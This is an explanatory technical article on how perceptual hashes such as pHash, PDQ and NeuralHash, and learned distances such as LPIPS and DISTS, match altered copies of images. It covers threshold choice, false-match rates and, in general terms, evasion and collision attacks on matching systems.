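# Learned perceptual distances and hash-based distances for detecting modified and adversarial images

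## Comparing images by distance: copies, edits and attacks

Image copy detection uses software to decide whether one image is an altered copy of another. Social platforms use it to stop people from re-uploading images that moderators have removed. Provenance services use it to recover the signed history that an image has lost, and AI developers use it to remove duplicates from their training data.

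The two main ways to compare images by distance are perceptual hashes and learned perceptual distances. A perceptual hash is a short code, often 64 or 256 bits long, computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. A learned perceptual distance is the distance between features that a neural network computes from each image. In the simplest case, each image's features are a single list of numbers called an embedding. Deep hashes combine the two methods by turning an embedding into the bits of a perceptual hash.

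### A news photograph and four copies

Suppose a press agency publishes a photograph of two ministers shaking hands in front of a crowd, and four altered copies appear online. A messaging app made the compressed copy by re-encoding the photograph as a JPEG at quality 75. A blogger made the cropped copy by keeping only the middle 70% of its width and height, which is about half the area. A forger made the face-swapped copy by pasting another person's face over one of the ministers, which changed perhaps 3% of the frame. The perturbed copy looks identical to the original, but someone has added a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

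Compression and cropping are usually benign transformations, changes that happen in ordinary handling and leave the image's meaning intact, but a crop that removed one of the ministers would not be benign. The faint pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make an algorithm give the wrong answer. The face swap is a third kind of change, which alters the picture's meaning and targets human viewers. The photograph is invented, but Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 21 ways of matching images on edits of these kinds and strengths in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They used patches from other photographs instead of a pasted face.

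### Why exact comparison fails

The oldest way to recognise a file is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Under the Secure Hash Standard of NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the input will very probably produce a different string. The new string also bears no resemblance to the old one, as Farid shows in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) with MD5, a widely used 128-bit hash. The MD5 hash of the paper's title begins 7b2cc72c; with the first letter in lower case, it begins 6df033f2. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, notes that changing one pixel of an image should likewise produce a hash with no similarity to the original hash.

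Equality is therefore the only meaningful comparison between two cryptographic hashes. All four copies of the handshake photograph have new hashes, and the compressed copy's hash is no closer to the original's than an unrelated photograph's would be. But different files almost never match by mistake, so Farid recommends that platforms keep exact hashing as a first layer, while noting that it is easy to evade, since stripping the metadata is enough to change the hash.

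After a terrorist livestreamed the attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million videos of it within 24 hours. Exact hashing could have stopped re-uploads of the identical file, but not the many versions that people had refilmed, edited or spliced. Provenance records have the same problem. C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media come from, ties a signed record of origin and edits to the exact bytes of a file. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that re-encoding, resizing or taking a screenshot strips or invalidates that record. The standard therefore allows a second link, which software computes from the content itself and looks up in a registry.

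### The matching rule

Measuring the distance between two images' codes, instead of checking whether the codes are equal, solves the problem of small changes. Farid introduces the idea with a deliberately crude code made of an image's average red, green and blue values. A photograph of a welder has the code (92, 88, 73) and a photograph of a sunflower has (155, 153, 17), so the straight-line distance between them is about 106. A resized copy of the welder might have the code (91, 88, 73), at a distance of 1. Too many images share the same three averages for this code to identify a picture, but the distance shows how much two codes differ.

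Every method in both families follows the same scheme. Let *r* be the reference image, the known image on file, and *q* the query image, the new one to be checked. Let *f* be the function that computes a code or an embedding, *s* a measure of similarity between two outputs of *f*, and τ the match threshold. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, write the rule as:

match(*r*, *q*) = 1 if *s*(*f*(*r*), *f*(*q*)) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

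For binary codes, *s* is usually the number of bits that agree or, equivalently, the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ. The codes 10110100 and 10010110 have a Hamming distance of 2. For embeddings, *s* is typically the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows, though some systems use Euclidean distance instead. Methods that use a distance reverse the inequality and declare a match when the distance is small enough. The registry computes *f*(*r*) once and stores it, so it can search without keeping the reference images.

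The rule does not refer to what an image depicts. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may.

The choice of τ determines which mistakes a system makes. Farid used a somewhat better code than the colour averages to measure the distance from the welder photograph to nine increasingly distorted versions of it and to two unrelated images. The distorted versions lay between 0.08 and 0.52, and the unrelated images at 0.60 and 0.63. A threshold of 0.55 would separate the two groups. At 0.35 the system would miss four of the nine copies, and at 0.62 it would accept one of the unrelated images. With millions of references, however, some unrelated image will nearly always lie closer than some heavily edited copy, so no threshold removes both kinds of error.

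### Detection rate and false-match rate

The detection rate is the share of altered copies that a system correctly traces to their original. Kazempourradi and colleagues count a copy as detected only if the true original is the best match in the registry and passes the threshold. This is stricter than requiring only that the original rank first, because some image always ranks first, even when nothing in the registry is related to the query.

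A false match is the opposite error, in which the system matches unrelated images that may look very different to a person. *MONET* (2026), a paper on building a large image dataset, shows a group of pictures whose 64-bit codes were at a Hamming distance of only 1. The pictures showed a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background, and the codes captured little beyond that layout. Ofcom reproduces two unrelated, unmanipulated photographs that have the same code under NeuralHash, a deep hash that Apple developed.

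False matches can be counted per comparison or per query, and confusing the two can put an estimate off by a factor of millions. The pair-level false-match rate is the share of comparisons, each between one query and one reference, in which unrelated images match. The query-level rate is the share of unrelated queries that match at least one reference in the registry. Because each query is compared with every reference, the query-level rate grows with the size of the registry, while the pair-level rate does not.

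If a registry holds *N* references and an unrelated query matches each with average probability *p*, the expected number of false matches for that query is *Np*. With 10 million references, even a pair-level rate of one in 10 million produces one false match per unrelated query on average.

If unrelated queries average one false match each, about 63% of them would get at least one if the comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because a small object on a plain background may match hundreds of references while a crowded street scene matches none. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that holds whether or not comparisons are independent: the probability of at least one false match is at most *Np*, or 1 if *Np* is greater than 1.

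To keep that probability below 1% with 10 million references, a service would need a false-match rate of one in a billion pairs. Rates that low are hard to measure. The benchmark compared 27,684 unrelated queries with 98,985 references to set its thresholds, or about 2.7 billion pairs. At one false match per billion pairs, fewer than three would occur, and every rate reported for the benchmark rests on at least five false matches. The lowest reported rate is one in 100 million, so a service with 10 million references would have to extrapolate from higher rates to set its threshold.

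Farid considers even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 untenable for a platform with billions of uploads a day. If that rate applies to each upload, it would mean 100,000 wrong matches for every billion uploads.

How many errors a service can tolerate depends on what it uses matches for. In a provenance service, a false match attaches the wrong history to a picture. On a platform that screens uploads, a false match may block a lawful image, and a missed copy may let an image of abuse circulate again. Farid observes that catching altered copies may matter less for legal adult pornography than for child sexual abuse material, so two services with the same software could reasonably choose different thresholds.

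### Three tasks that a distance can serve

People use image distances for at least three purposes, and a method that does well at one can be useless for another.

Copy identification means finding the known original of an altered copy. It needs a registry of references, which can store codes instead of the images themselves. A good method ignores most changes, because it must link compressed, cropped, face-swapped and perturbed copies of a press photograph to the same original.

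Change measurement determines how much an image differs from its original, and often where. The system needs the original or detailed features from it, and must align the two images before comparing them. It outputs a number or a map of differences.

Adversarial-input detection means identifying inputs built to fool a model, such as a classifier that sorts pictures into permitted and forbidden. The defender usually has no reference image, because an attacker can photograph a new scene, perturb the file and upload it, and no registry will hold the clean version. The defender then has to rely on the input itself and how the model responds to it.

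For the press photograph, the right answers are these:

| Copy | Copy identification | Change measurement | Adversarial-input detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Match | Slight change over the whole frame | No alarm |
| Cropped | Match | Missing edges, little change in the rest | No alarm |
| Face-swapped | Match | Large change in one small region | No alarm |
| Perturbed | Match | Almost no change | Alarm |

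As the face-swapped copy shows, a match does not prove that an image is authentic. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, a network trained to recognise copies ranked the true original first for 97.9% of 6,000 partly edited images, with edits covering up to a quarter of the frame. Such a method is, they write, "by design, not a tamper detector". The match does provide the original, which a person or program can compare with the copy to look for the edit. The perturbed copy shows the limit of measuring change, since the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a model.

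### What an attacker may want

Tests with compression and cropping measure how well a method handles typical changes. An attacker searches for the most damaging change of a given size, so a method can do well on these tests and still fail completely against an attack. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker has three main goals against a matching system.

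Evasion means altering a known image so that it no longer matches its reference. For small perturbations, Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the query matched before the attack but not after it, and the total change stays within a fixed budget. If the faint pattern in the perturbed copy was designed for evasion, the agency's registry would fail to recognise a picture that looks exactly like its own. If the pattern was aimed at a classifier instead, the copy might still match.

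In a forged match, also called a targeted collision, someone alters an unrelated image so that it falsely matches a chosen reference. This could be used to attach the press photograph's credentials to a different picture, or to get an innocent picture flagged as a forbidden one. A forged match is the same as the accidental matches described earlier, except that it is deliberate.

In an inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs part of an image from its stored hash or embedding, without needing to submit anything. Organisations share hashes of illegal images on the understanding that nobody can turn them back into pictures, and anyone who obtains a C2PA record can read the hash or embedding it contains.

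In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the algorithm's internals and, in Sun and colleagues' definition, the threshold and any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the internals and must work from the system's responses to test images, or craft the change on a different model and hope it also works on the target. A company can try to limit attackers to black-box attacks by keeping its algorithm secret. This is harder when the matching software runs on users' devices because, as Ofcom notes, an attacker can reverse engineer the application to extract parts of the hash function or the database.

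## How hash-based distances work

The matching rule needs a function *f* that turns an image into a code. The older perceptual hashes all compute this code in much the same way. They convert the image to greyscale, shrink it, process the small version mathematically and reduce each resulting number to one bit. *Similarity at scale*, an online explainer from the technology co-operative Hypha, illustrates each stage.

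Every stage discards information. Colour can be discarded because the essential content of an image lies in its luminance, or brightness (Zauner, 2010, *Implementation and Benchmarking of Perceptual Image Hash Functions*). Shrinking removes fine detail, which compression and resizing tend to damage anyway. The last stage records only whether a number is above or below a cut-off, so small changes usually don't change the resulting bit.

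### An average hash worked by hand

The average hash is the simplest of these methods and skips the mathematical transform. It shrinks the image to an 8×8 grid of grey squares and calculates their mean brightness. Each square at least as bright as the mean becomes a 1 and each darker square becomes a 0, which gives a 64-bit code.

The table shows the brightness values of an invented 4×4 image, small enough to work through by hand. It also shows the same image brightened by 30 and the same image shifted one column to the right. In the shifted version, the new left column copies the original left column.

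| | Original | Brightened by 30 | Shifted right by one column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 200, 190, 60, 50 | 230, 220, 90, 80 | 200, 200, 190, 60 |
| Row 2 | 180, 170, 70, 40 | 210, 200, 100, 70 | 180, 180, 170, 70 |
| Row 3 | 90, 80, 150, 160 | 120, 110, 180, 190 | 90, 90, 80, 150 |
| Row 4 | 30, 20, 140, 130 | 60, 50, 170, 160 | 30, 30, 20, 140 |
| Mean | 110 | 140 | 117.5 |
| Hash | 1100 1100 0011 0011 | 1100 1100 0011 0011 | 1110 1110 0001 0001 |
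| Distance from original | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Brightening raises every square and the mean by 30, so each square stays on the same side of the mean. Multiplying all the values by a constant has no effect either. The hash changes only when values reach the maximum of 255. Adding 170 to the original would bring nine squares to that maximum and flip three bits.

The shift flips four bits, all in the third column, because the boundary between light and dark has moved across it. The same shift can flip more bits in a finer pattern. If the image had alternating light and dark columns that continued beyond the frame, a shift of one column would flip all 16 bits. The Hamming distance counts the flips but doesn't record where they are, so it loses the clue that the four flips in the first example line up in a column.

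Cropping causes the same kind of shift. The cropped copy of the handshake photograph keeps the middle 70% of the width. When software stretches that part to fill the grid, content near the edges moves outwards by up to 15% of the width, which is more than one column of an 8×8 grid. The compressed copy should have almost the same hash as the original, since re-encoding alters fine texture but barely changes the average of a square. The swapped face has an area of about two squares and could flip only a few bits.

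### pHash and the cosine transform

pHash compares broad patterns of light and dark instead of individual squares. It finds them with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a row of brightness values as a sum of cosine waves. For a row of *N* values *x*[0] to *x*[*N* − 1], Zauner gives the strength, or coefficient, of wave *n* as:

*X*[*n*] = √(2/*N*) × Σ *x*[*m*] cos((2*m* + 1)*n*π / 2*N*), summed over *m* from 0 to *N* − 1.

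The top row of the grid above (200, 190, 60, 50) has the coefficients 353.6, 133.2, 0 and −44.3. The first measures overall brightness, the second measures how much the row darkens from left to right, and the others measure finer variation. Brightening the row by 30 raises the first coefficient to 438.4 and leaves the other three unchanged, because each of their waves adds up to zero across the row.

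For a whole image, software applies the transform to the rows and then to the columns. The open-source pHash library, which Zauner describes, computes its code in six steps:

1. Convert the image to greyscale, using only its luminance.
2. Smooth it by replacing each pixel with the average of the 7×7 pixels around it.
3. Resize it to 32×32 pixels.
4. Apply the two-dimensional cosine transform.
5. Keep an 8×8 block of low-frequency coefficients, leaving out the very lowest frequencies.
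6. Find the median of the 64 coefficients, and write a 1 for each coefficient at or above the median and a 0 for each one below it.

Uniform brightening does not affect the hash because the block leaves out the coefficient for overall brightness. Changing the contrast multiplies the coefficients and their median by the same factor, so the bits also stay the same. JPEG compression applies the same kind of transform to small blocks of pixels, and it works because most of an image's signal lies in a few low-frequency components. pHash takes its bits from those components because they usually change little when people edit or compress an image.

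### PDQ

Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ as open-source software in 2019 so that companies could share hashes of material such as terrorist propaganda. According to the announcement, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), pHash inspired PDQ, but PDQ is a distinct algorithm built from scratch.

An implementation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, first reduces the image to at most 512×512 pixels and converts it to luminance. *Facebook的PDQ与TMK+PDQF*, which reproduces part of Meta's technical description on the Chinese developer site CSDN, gives luminance as 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. These weights follow human vision, unlike a plain average of the three colours.

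Next, PDQ smooths the picture and shrinks it to 64×64 pixels. It applies a sliding average along the rows and columns twice, so each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of a neighbourhood in the large one. This makes the result less sensitive to slight crops and shifts than selecting single pixels would. A cosine transform then reduces the 64×64 image to a 16×16 block of low-frequency coefficients, and PDQ compares each coefficient with the block's median to produce 256 bits.

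Because PDQ uses the median, half the bits in nearly every hash are 1s. The number of possible hashes is therefore about a twentieth of 2²⁵⁶, which is still extremely large. Distances between hashes are almost always even, because a hash that loses a 1 in one place must gain one elsewhere.

Images with almost no structure are the exception. In a photograph of a blank wall, many coefficients are nearly equal, so tiny variations determine which of them exceed the median. The hash of a perfectly uniform image consists of 256 zeros. PDQ therefore computes a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how strongly brightness varies from pixel to pixel in the 64×64 image. The documentation of another implementation, pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026), recommends discarding hashes that score below 50.

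According to Meta's description, as reproduced on CSDN, random pairs of hashes differ by 128 bits on average, with a range of roughly 90 to 160. Meta reports good results when systems declare a match at a distance of 30 or less. The recommended threshold for the implementation on pkg.go.dev is 31, which gives the same matches when distances are even.

### PhotoDNA

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the de facto standard for detecting known images of child sexual abuse, but outsiders know much less about it. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) because Microsoft controls access to it. Kazempourradi and colleagues also excluded it because its licence covers only child-safety work.

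Microsoft has not published a full specification of PhotoDNA. Reconstructions by outside researchers suggest that it normalises the image, measures how sharply brightness changes from point to point, divides the picture into regions and joins the regional measurements into one code. This makes it sensitive mainly to edges. The reconstructions compare two codes by adding up the absolute or squared differences between their numbers, so results about Hamming distances do not directly apply to PhotoDNA.

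### Deep hashes: from an embedding to bits

Deep hashes replace the hand-written steps with a neural network. They usually turn the network's embedding into bits by projecting it onto several fixed directions and keeping only the signs.

To project an embedding onto a direction, software multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. For example, the projection of the embedding (3, 1) onto the direction (1, −2) is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so the first bit is 1. Its projection onto (−1, 1) is −2, which is negative, so the second bit is 0. If a small edit to the image moved the embedding to (2.8, 1.5), the projections would be −0.2 and −1.3, so only the first bit would flip.

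Each direction defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the space of embeddings. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), each bit records which side of its hyperplane the embedding lies on. A small change to the embedding can therefore flip only the bits whose hyperplanes are close to it. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) traces the use of random hyperplanes to a 2002 paper by Charikar.

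The Hamming distance between such codes estimates the angle θ between the embeddings. A random hyperplane crosses the plane containing both embeddings in a line, and all directions of that line are equally likely over a half-turn of π. The line separates the embeddings only when it falls within the angle between them, which happens with probability θ/π. Two codes of *M* bits therefore differ in *M*θ/π bits on average. *Structured-Condensed Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2026) includes a proof.

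Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart. On average, their codes would differ in about 14 of 96 bits, with a standard deviation of 3.4 bits, or 37 of 256 bits, with a standard deviation of 5.6 bits. The random error is a smaller share of the longer code, so the longer code preserves more of the embedding's information.

Apple designed NeuralHash to scan for known abuse images on users' own devices. According to *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022), it extracts features from an image with a convolutional network, multiplies them by a randomised matrix, and keeps the signs of the results as 96 bits. McKeown and Buchanan ran a copy of the model extracted from an iPhone firmware image. The matrix file's name includes "128x96", which indicates that the matrix turns 128 features into 96 projections.

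Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, built **DINOHash** on DINOv2, a general-purpose network whose training makes its embeddings change little when someone crops, blurs or recolours an image. Their version of DINOv2 produces 768 numbers. Whitening reduces these to 96 numbers that are uncorrelated across the training images, and the sign of each number gives one bit of the hash. The aim is for each bit to be equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the others, so that unrelated images share a code as rarely as possible. Whitening does not guarantee this, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other, and statistics from the training images may not suit other kinds of images. The researchers also trained the network to resist adversarial perturbations.

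Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a small version of DINOv2 that produces an embedding of 384 numbers. They multiplied this embedding by a 384×256 matrix of random numbers, generated from a secret seed, and kept only the sign of each result. The code takes up 256 bits, against 12,288 for the embedding. Anyone can run DINOv2, but without the seed they should not be able to interpret a stored code or compute a matching one. However, two organisations with different seeds cannot compare their codes.

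"Learned" describes where the features come from and "hash-based" describes the form of the output, so the two categories overlap:

| | Output is a string of bits | Output is a list of larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | Average hash, pHash, PDQ | PhotoDNA, as reconstructed |
| Learned features | NeuralHash, DINOHash, keyed projection | DINOv2 embedding |

### How often random codes would match

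Zauner lists the properties of an ideal perceptual hash, one of which is that every possible code should be equally likely. The bits would then be fair and independent, and simple probability would give the false-match rate. For two random codes of *n* bits, the chance that at most *t* bits differ is:

P(distance ≤ *t*) = 2⁻ⁿ × Σ C(*n*, *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *t*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* positions out of *n*. Singhi and colleagues use the equivalent formula for matching bits to calculate false-positive rates for DINOHash.

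| Code length | Differing bits allowed | Chance that two random codes match |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 64 | 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 64 | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 256 | 31 | 8.3 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 256 | 80 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With ideal bits, a 64-bit code could allow 8 differing bits, or 12.5% of its length, and still achieve the false-match rate of one in a billion pairs required for a registry of 10 million images. A 256-bit code could allow 80, or 31%. Longer codes can allow a larger share of differing bits because random distances cluster more tightly around half the code's length, with a standard deviation of 4 bits out of 64 but only 8 out of 256. Both thresholds are six standard deviations below the average.

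PDQ's threshold is set at 31 instead of 80 because its bits are not ideal. Many photographs share a layout, such as a bright sky above darker ground or a subject in the middle of a plain background. Neighbouring squares tend to have similar brightness, so the bits of an average hash come in runs, and each bit helps to predict the next. Some collections also contain near-copies that count as different items, such as the same artwork printed on several phone cases.

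Ideal 64-bit codes could allow 10 differing bits at a false-match rate of one in 100 million pairs. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tried to set a threshold at that rate for pHash on a catalogue of product photographs, even a distance of zero was too permissive. This means that more than one in 100 million unrelated pairs had identical codes, while the formula predicts fewer than one in 10 billion billion. Product photographs are an especially hard case because they have plain backgrounds and repeated designs.

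### Distances in a million photographs

McKeown and Buchanan measured how far real photographs depart from this ideal. They took a collection of one million Flickr images, removed byte-identical files, and compared each image with 50 others chosen at random, which gave about 50 million distances per hash. They also made seven altered versions of each of 250,000 images and measured the distance from each version to its original.

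Besides pHash, PDQ and NeuralHash, they tested three other hashes. Blockhash uses the average brightness of blocks, Wavehash uses a wavelet transform in place of the cosine transform, and the third is a 44-bit hash of colours. The next table gives their results for unrelated images as fractions of the code length. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the number of fair, independent bits that would produce the same spread, which is 0.25 divided by the square of the measured standard deviation.

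| Hash | Bits | Mean distance | Standard deviation if bits were ideal | Measured standard deviation | Equivalent independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 256 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 243 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 0.497 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 69 |
| pHash | 64 | 0.490 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 59 |
| Blockhash | 256 | 0.492 | 0.031 | 0.079 | 41 |
| Wavehash | 64 | 0.485 | 0.063 | 0.124 | 16 |

PDQ and pHash come close to the ideal, while Blockhash, which has as many bits as PDQ, spreads its distances as widely as a random code of about 41 bits. PDQ and pHash use a cosine transform, which separates broad patterns from one another, whereas Blockhash uses the brightness of blocks, and neighbouring blocks tend to have similar brightness. A mean distance close to a half does not guarantee that a hash distinguishes images well. Wavehash has such a mean, yet it assigned the same code to one group of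 5,527 images. The colour hash did worse, with three such groups of more than 20,000 images each.

The spread describes typical pairs, but false matches come from unusually close ones. McKeown and Buchanan found at least one pair of supposedly unrelated images whose PDQ hashes differed in only 10 bits. Random codes would essentially never come that close in 50 million comparisons. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the pair may have been two versions of the same photograph.

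Shared decoration, such as a border, also reduces the distance between unrelated images. When the researchers added a 30-pixel black border to every picture, the average distance between unrelated images fell from 0.49 to 0.33 for Blockhash and from 0.49 to 0.43 for pHash. PDQ's average fell only to 0.48, and NeuralHash's hardly changed.

For the altered copies, these are the average percentages of bits that differed from the original:

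| Edit | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Watermark in one corner | 12.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 16.9 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 26.6 | 39.5 | 7.6 |
| Mirroring | 49.0 | 49.8 | 28.2 |

PDQ's usual threshold is 31 bits, or 12% of the hash's length. Compressed copies differ from their originals by far fewer bits on average, but the mild crop changes 83 bits. A cropped copy is still much closer to its original than a typical unrelated image is, so a search may rank the original first even though its distance exceeds the threshold.

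Cropping probably affects PDQ more than pHash because PDQ includes higher frequencies. Wave *n* completes *n*/2 cycles across the image, so moving content by 5% of the width shifts it by a fifth of a cycle at frequency 8, the highest that pHash keeps. At around frequency 16, near the top of PDQ's range, the same movement is two-fifths of a cycle, close to the half cycle that would turn a peak into a trough. The extra bits that make PDQ better at distinguishing unrelated images also make it more sensitive to small shifts.

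NeuralHash changed least under cropping, borders and watermarks. McKeown and Buchanan took this as a sign that learned hashes may cope well with simple edits by ordinary users, but their crop was mild and they didn't test deliberate attacks on the network. Some images also did much worse than average. For nearly every combination of hash and edit, at least one image's hash ended up very far from the original's. Even JPEG compression changed 45% of the bits in one PDQ hash.

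Under pHash and PDQ, a mirrored copy's hash looks unrelated to the original's. Flipping an image from left to right reverses the sign of every second column of cosine coefficients and leaves the others unchanged. Because the median coefficient is usually near zero, about half of the coefficients move to the other side of it, and about half of the bits flip. According to documentation on Lib.rs, a catalogue of software packages, a program can derive the PDQ hashes of mirrored and rotated versions from a single transform by rearranging its coefficients or changing their signs. A service can then compare all eight orientations of a query with its registry without processing the image eight times, although each additional comparison is another chance for a false match.

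## How learned perceptual distances work

A neural network's training determines which image features affect a learned perceptual distance, whereas a programmer chooses the features for a hand-designed hash. LPIPS and its successors are trained using human judgements of how alike two images look, while SSCD is trained to recognise copies. The two kinds of training can produce opposite results for the same pair of images.

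### LPIPS step by step

Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to how different they look to people. Blurring a photograph is obvious to the eye but changes most pixel values only slightly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which instead compares the signals that the two images produce inside a neural network. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so identical images score 0 and larger values mean a greater difference.

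They started from networks that already classified photographs, such as AlexNet. Each layer of such a network applies many filters at every position in the image. The output of one filter is a channel, and its value at one position is an activation. LPIPS compares activations in six steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and keep the activations from several layers.
2. At each position, scale the list of activations across all channels so that its squares add up to 1.
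3. Subtract one image's scaled list from the other's.
4. Multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's weight.
5. Square the results and add them up across channels.
6. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the averages of all layers.

As a formula:

*d*(*x*, *x*₀) = Σₗ (1/*P*ₗ) Σₚ ‖*w*ₗ ⊙ (*a*ₗₚ − *b*ₗₚ)‖²

Here *a*ₗₚ and *b*ₗₚ are the scaled lists of the two images at position *p* of layer *l*, *P*ₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and *w*ₗ is its list of channel weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ‖ ‖² means adding up the squares of the entries.

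The next table works through an invented layer with two channels and two positions. The channel weights are 1 and 0.5.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, original | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Activations, copy | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Scaled, original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Scaled, copy | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Difference | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Weighted difference | (−0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
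| Sum of squares | 0.05 | 0 |

The layer's average is 0.025. If the other layers added 0.015, the LPIPS distance would be 0.04.

At position 2, the copy's activations are half as strong as the original's, but the distance is 0 because the scaling keeps only the relative strengths of the channels. LPIPS applies the weights before squaring, so a weight of 0.5 cuts a channel's contribution to a quarter. If both weights were 1, position 1 would contribute 0.08, which is twice 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists (0.96). Unweighted LPIPS is therefore a cosine distance measured at each position.

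### The human judgements behind the weights

To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements in a dataset called BAPPS. For each judgement, a person saw a 64×64-pixel patch and two distorted versions, and took about three seconds to choose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, JPEG compression and the flawed outputs of 96 small neural networks. Some test patches came from real software for tasks such as enlarging or colourising pictures.

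The patches were small partly so that people would not judge them by subject matter. People can compare images in several respects, so there is no single right answer to whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle.

Training used about 300,000 of the judgements. For each example, the software computed the LPIPS distance from the original to each of the two distorted versions. A small additional network turned the two distances into a predicted probability that a person would choose one version over the other. Training then adjusted the channel weights to bring the predictions closer to the actual choices. The weights could not be negative, because a larger difference in one channel should never reduce the distance between two images.

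The AlexNet version has 1,152 weights, and about half of them ended up at 0. The share was 80% in the first layer, whose filters mostly respond to edges and colours, and 28% in the last.

The researchers measured how often each method agreed with a human choice, averaged over six test sets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| SSIM, a standard formula comparing local brightness, contrast and structure | 63.1% |
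| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 63.2% |
| Network with random filters | 64.3% |
| AlexNet trained to classify, all channels weighted equally | 68.9% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 69.8% |
| One person compared with the others | 73.9% |

A method can score higher than the human figure. If four of five people choose the same version, a method that also chooses it scores 80%, while a person who has an 80% chance of choosing it scores only 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

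Most of LPIPS's advantage comes from the classifier's features, and the human judgements add less than one percentage point. Retraining the whole network on the judgements raised AlexNet's agreement with human judgements from 78.7% to 80.6% on the artificial distortions, but lowered it from 65.3% to 64.3% on the outputs of real software. The classifier with no human data scored 65.0% on those outputs, so the retrained network had probably overfitted to the distortions in the training set.

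A second experiment tested whether the choices reflected what people could see. People saw an original and a distorted version for one second each and said whether the two patches were the same. Across the methods tested, scores on this task correlated with scores on the first at 0.93.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that features that work better for classification also predict perceived similarity better. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 finding by Kumar and colleagues that classification performance and perceptual prediction can be negatively correlated, so replacing AlexNet with a more accurate classifier may make LPIPS worse.

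### What DISTS and DreamSim changed

LPIPS compares the two images position by position. This is a problem for textures such as gravel or grass, where two patches can look equally good to a person even though no stone or blade is in the same place. DISTS, which *Image Quality Assessment* (2020) introduced, compares each channel over the whole image instead. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) gives its formula, which in simplified notation is:

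DISTS(*x*, *y*) = 1 − Σ (α × *texture similarity* + β × *structure similarity*), summed over all channels of all layers.

The texture term compares a channel's average activation in the two images, and the structure term measures whether the activations rise and fall in the same places. The weights α and β are positive and add up to 1 overall, so identical images have a distance of 0. Training fits the weights to human ratings of image quality and favors small distances between different samples of the same texture. DISTS also treats the original pixels as an extra set of channels, which prevents two different images from producing identical features.

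*Image Quality Assessment* tested DISTS on two sets of textures, one with 105 synthetic versions of 21 originals and the other with seven distortions of each of 10 photographs. DISTS scores correlated with human opinion at 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the set and the measure. But DISTS's tolerance for swapped texture is a drawback for identifying copies, because two separate photographs of the same gravel path may have a small distance between them.

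*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) deals with larger differences. It argues that earlier metrics captured colour and texture but missed layout, pose and content. The researchers generated sets of three images that varied in such respects, including perspective and the number of objects, and asked people which of two images was closer to the third. They wanted judgements that were almost automatic and that all observers shared. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets, according to *DiffSim* (2024).

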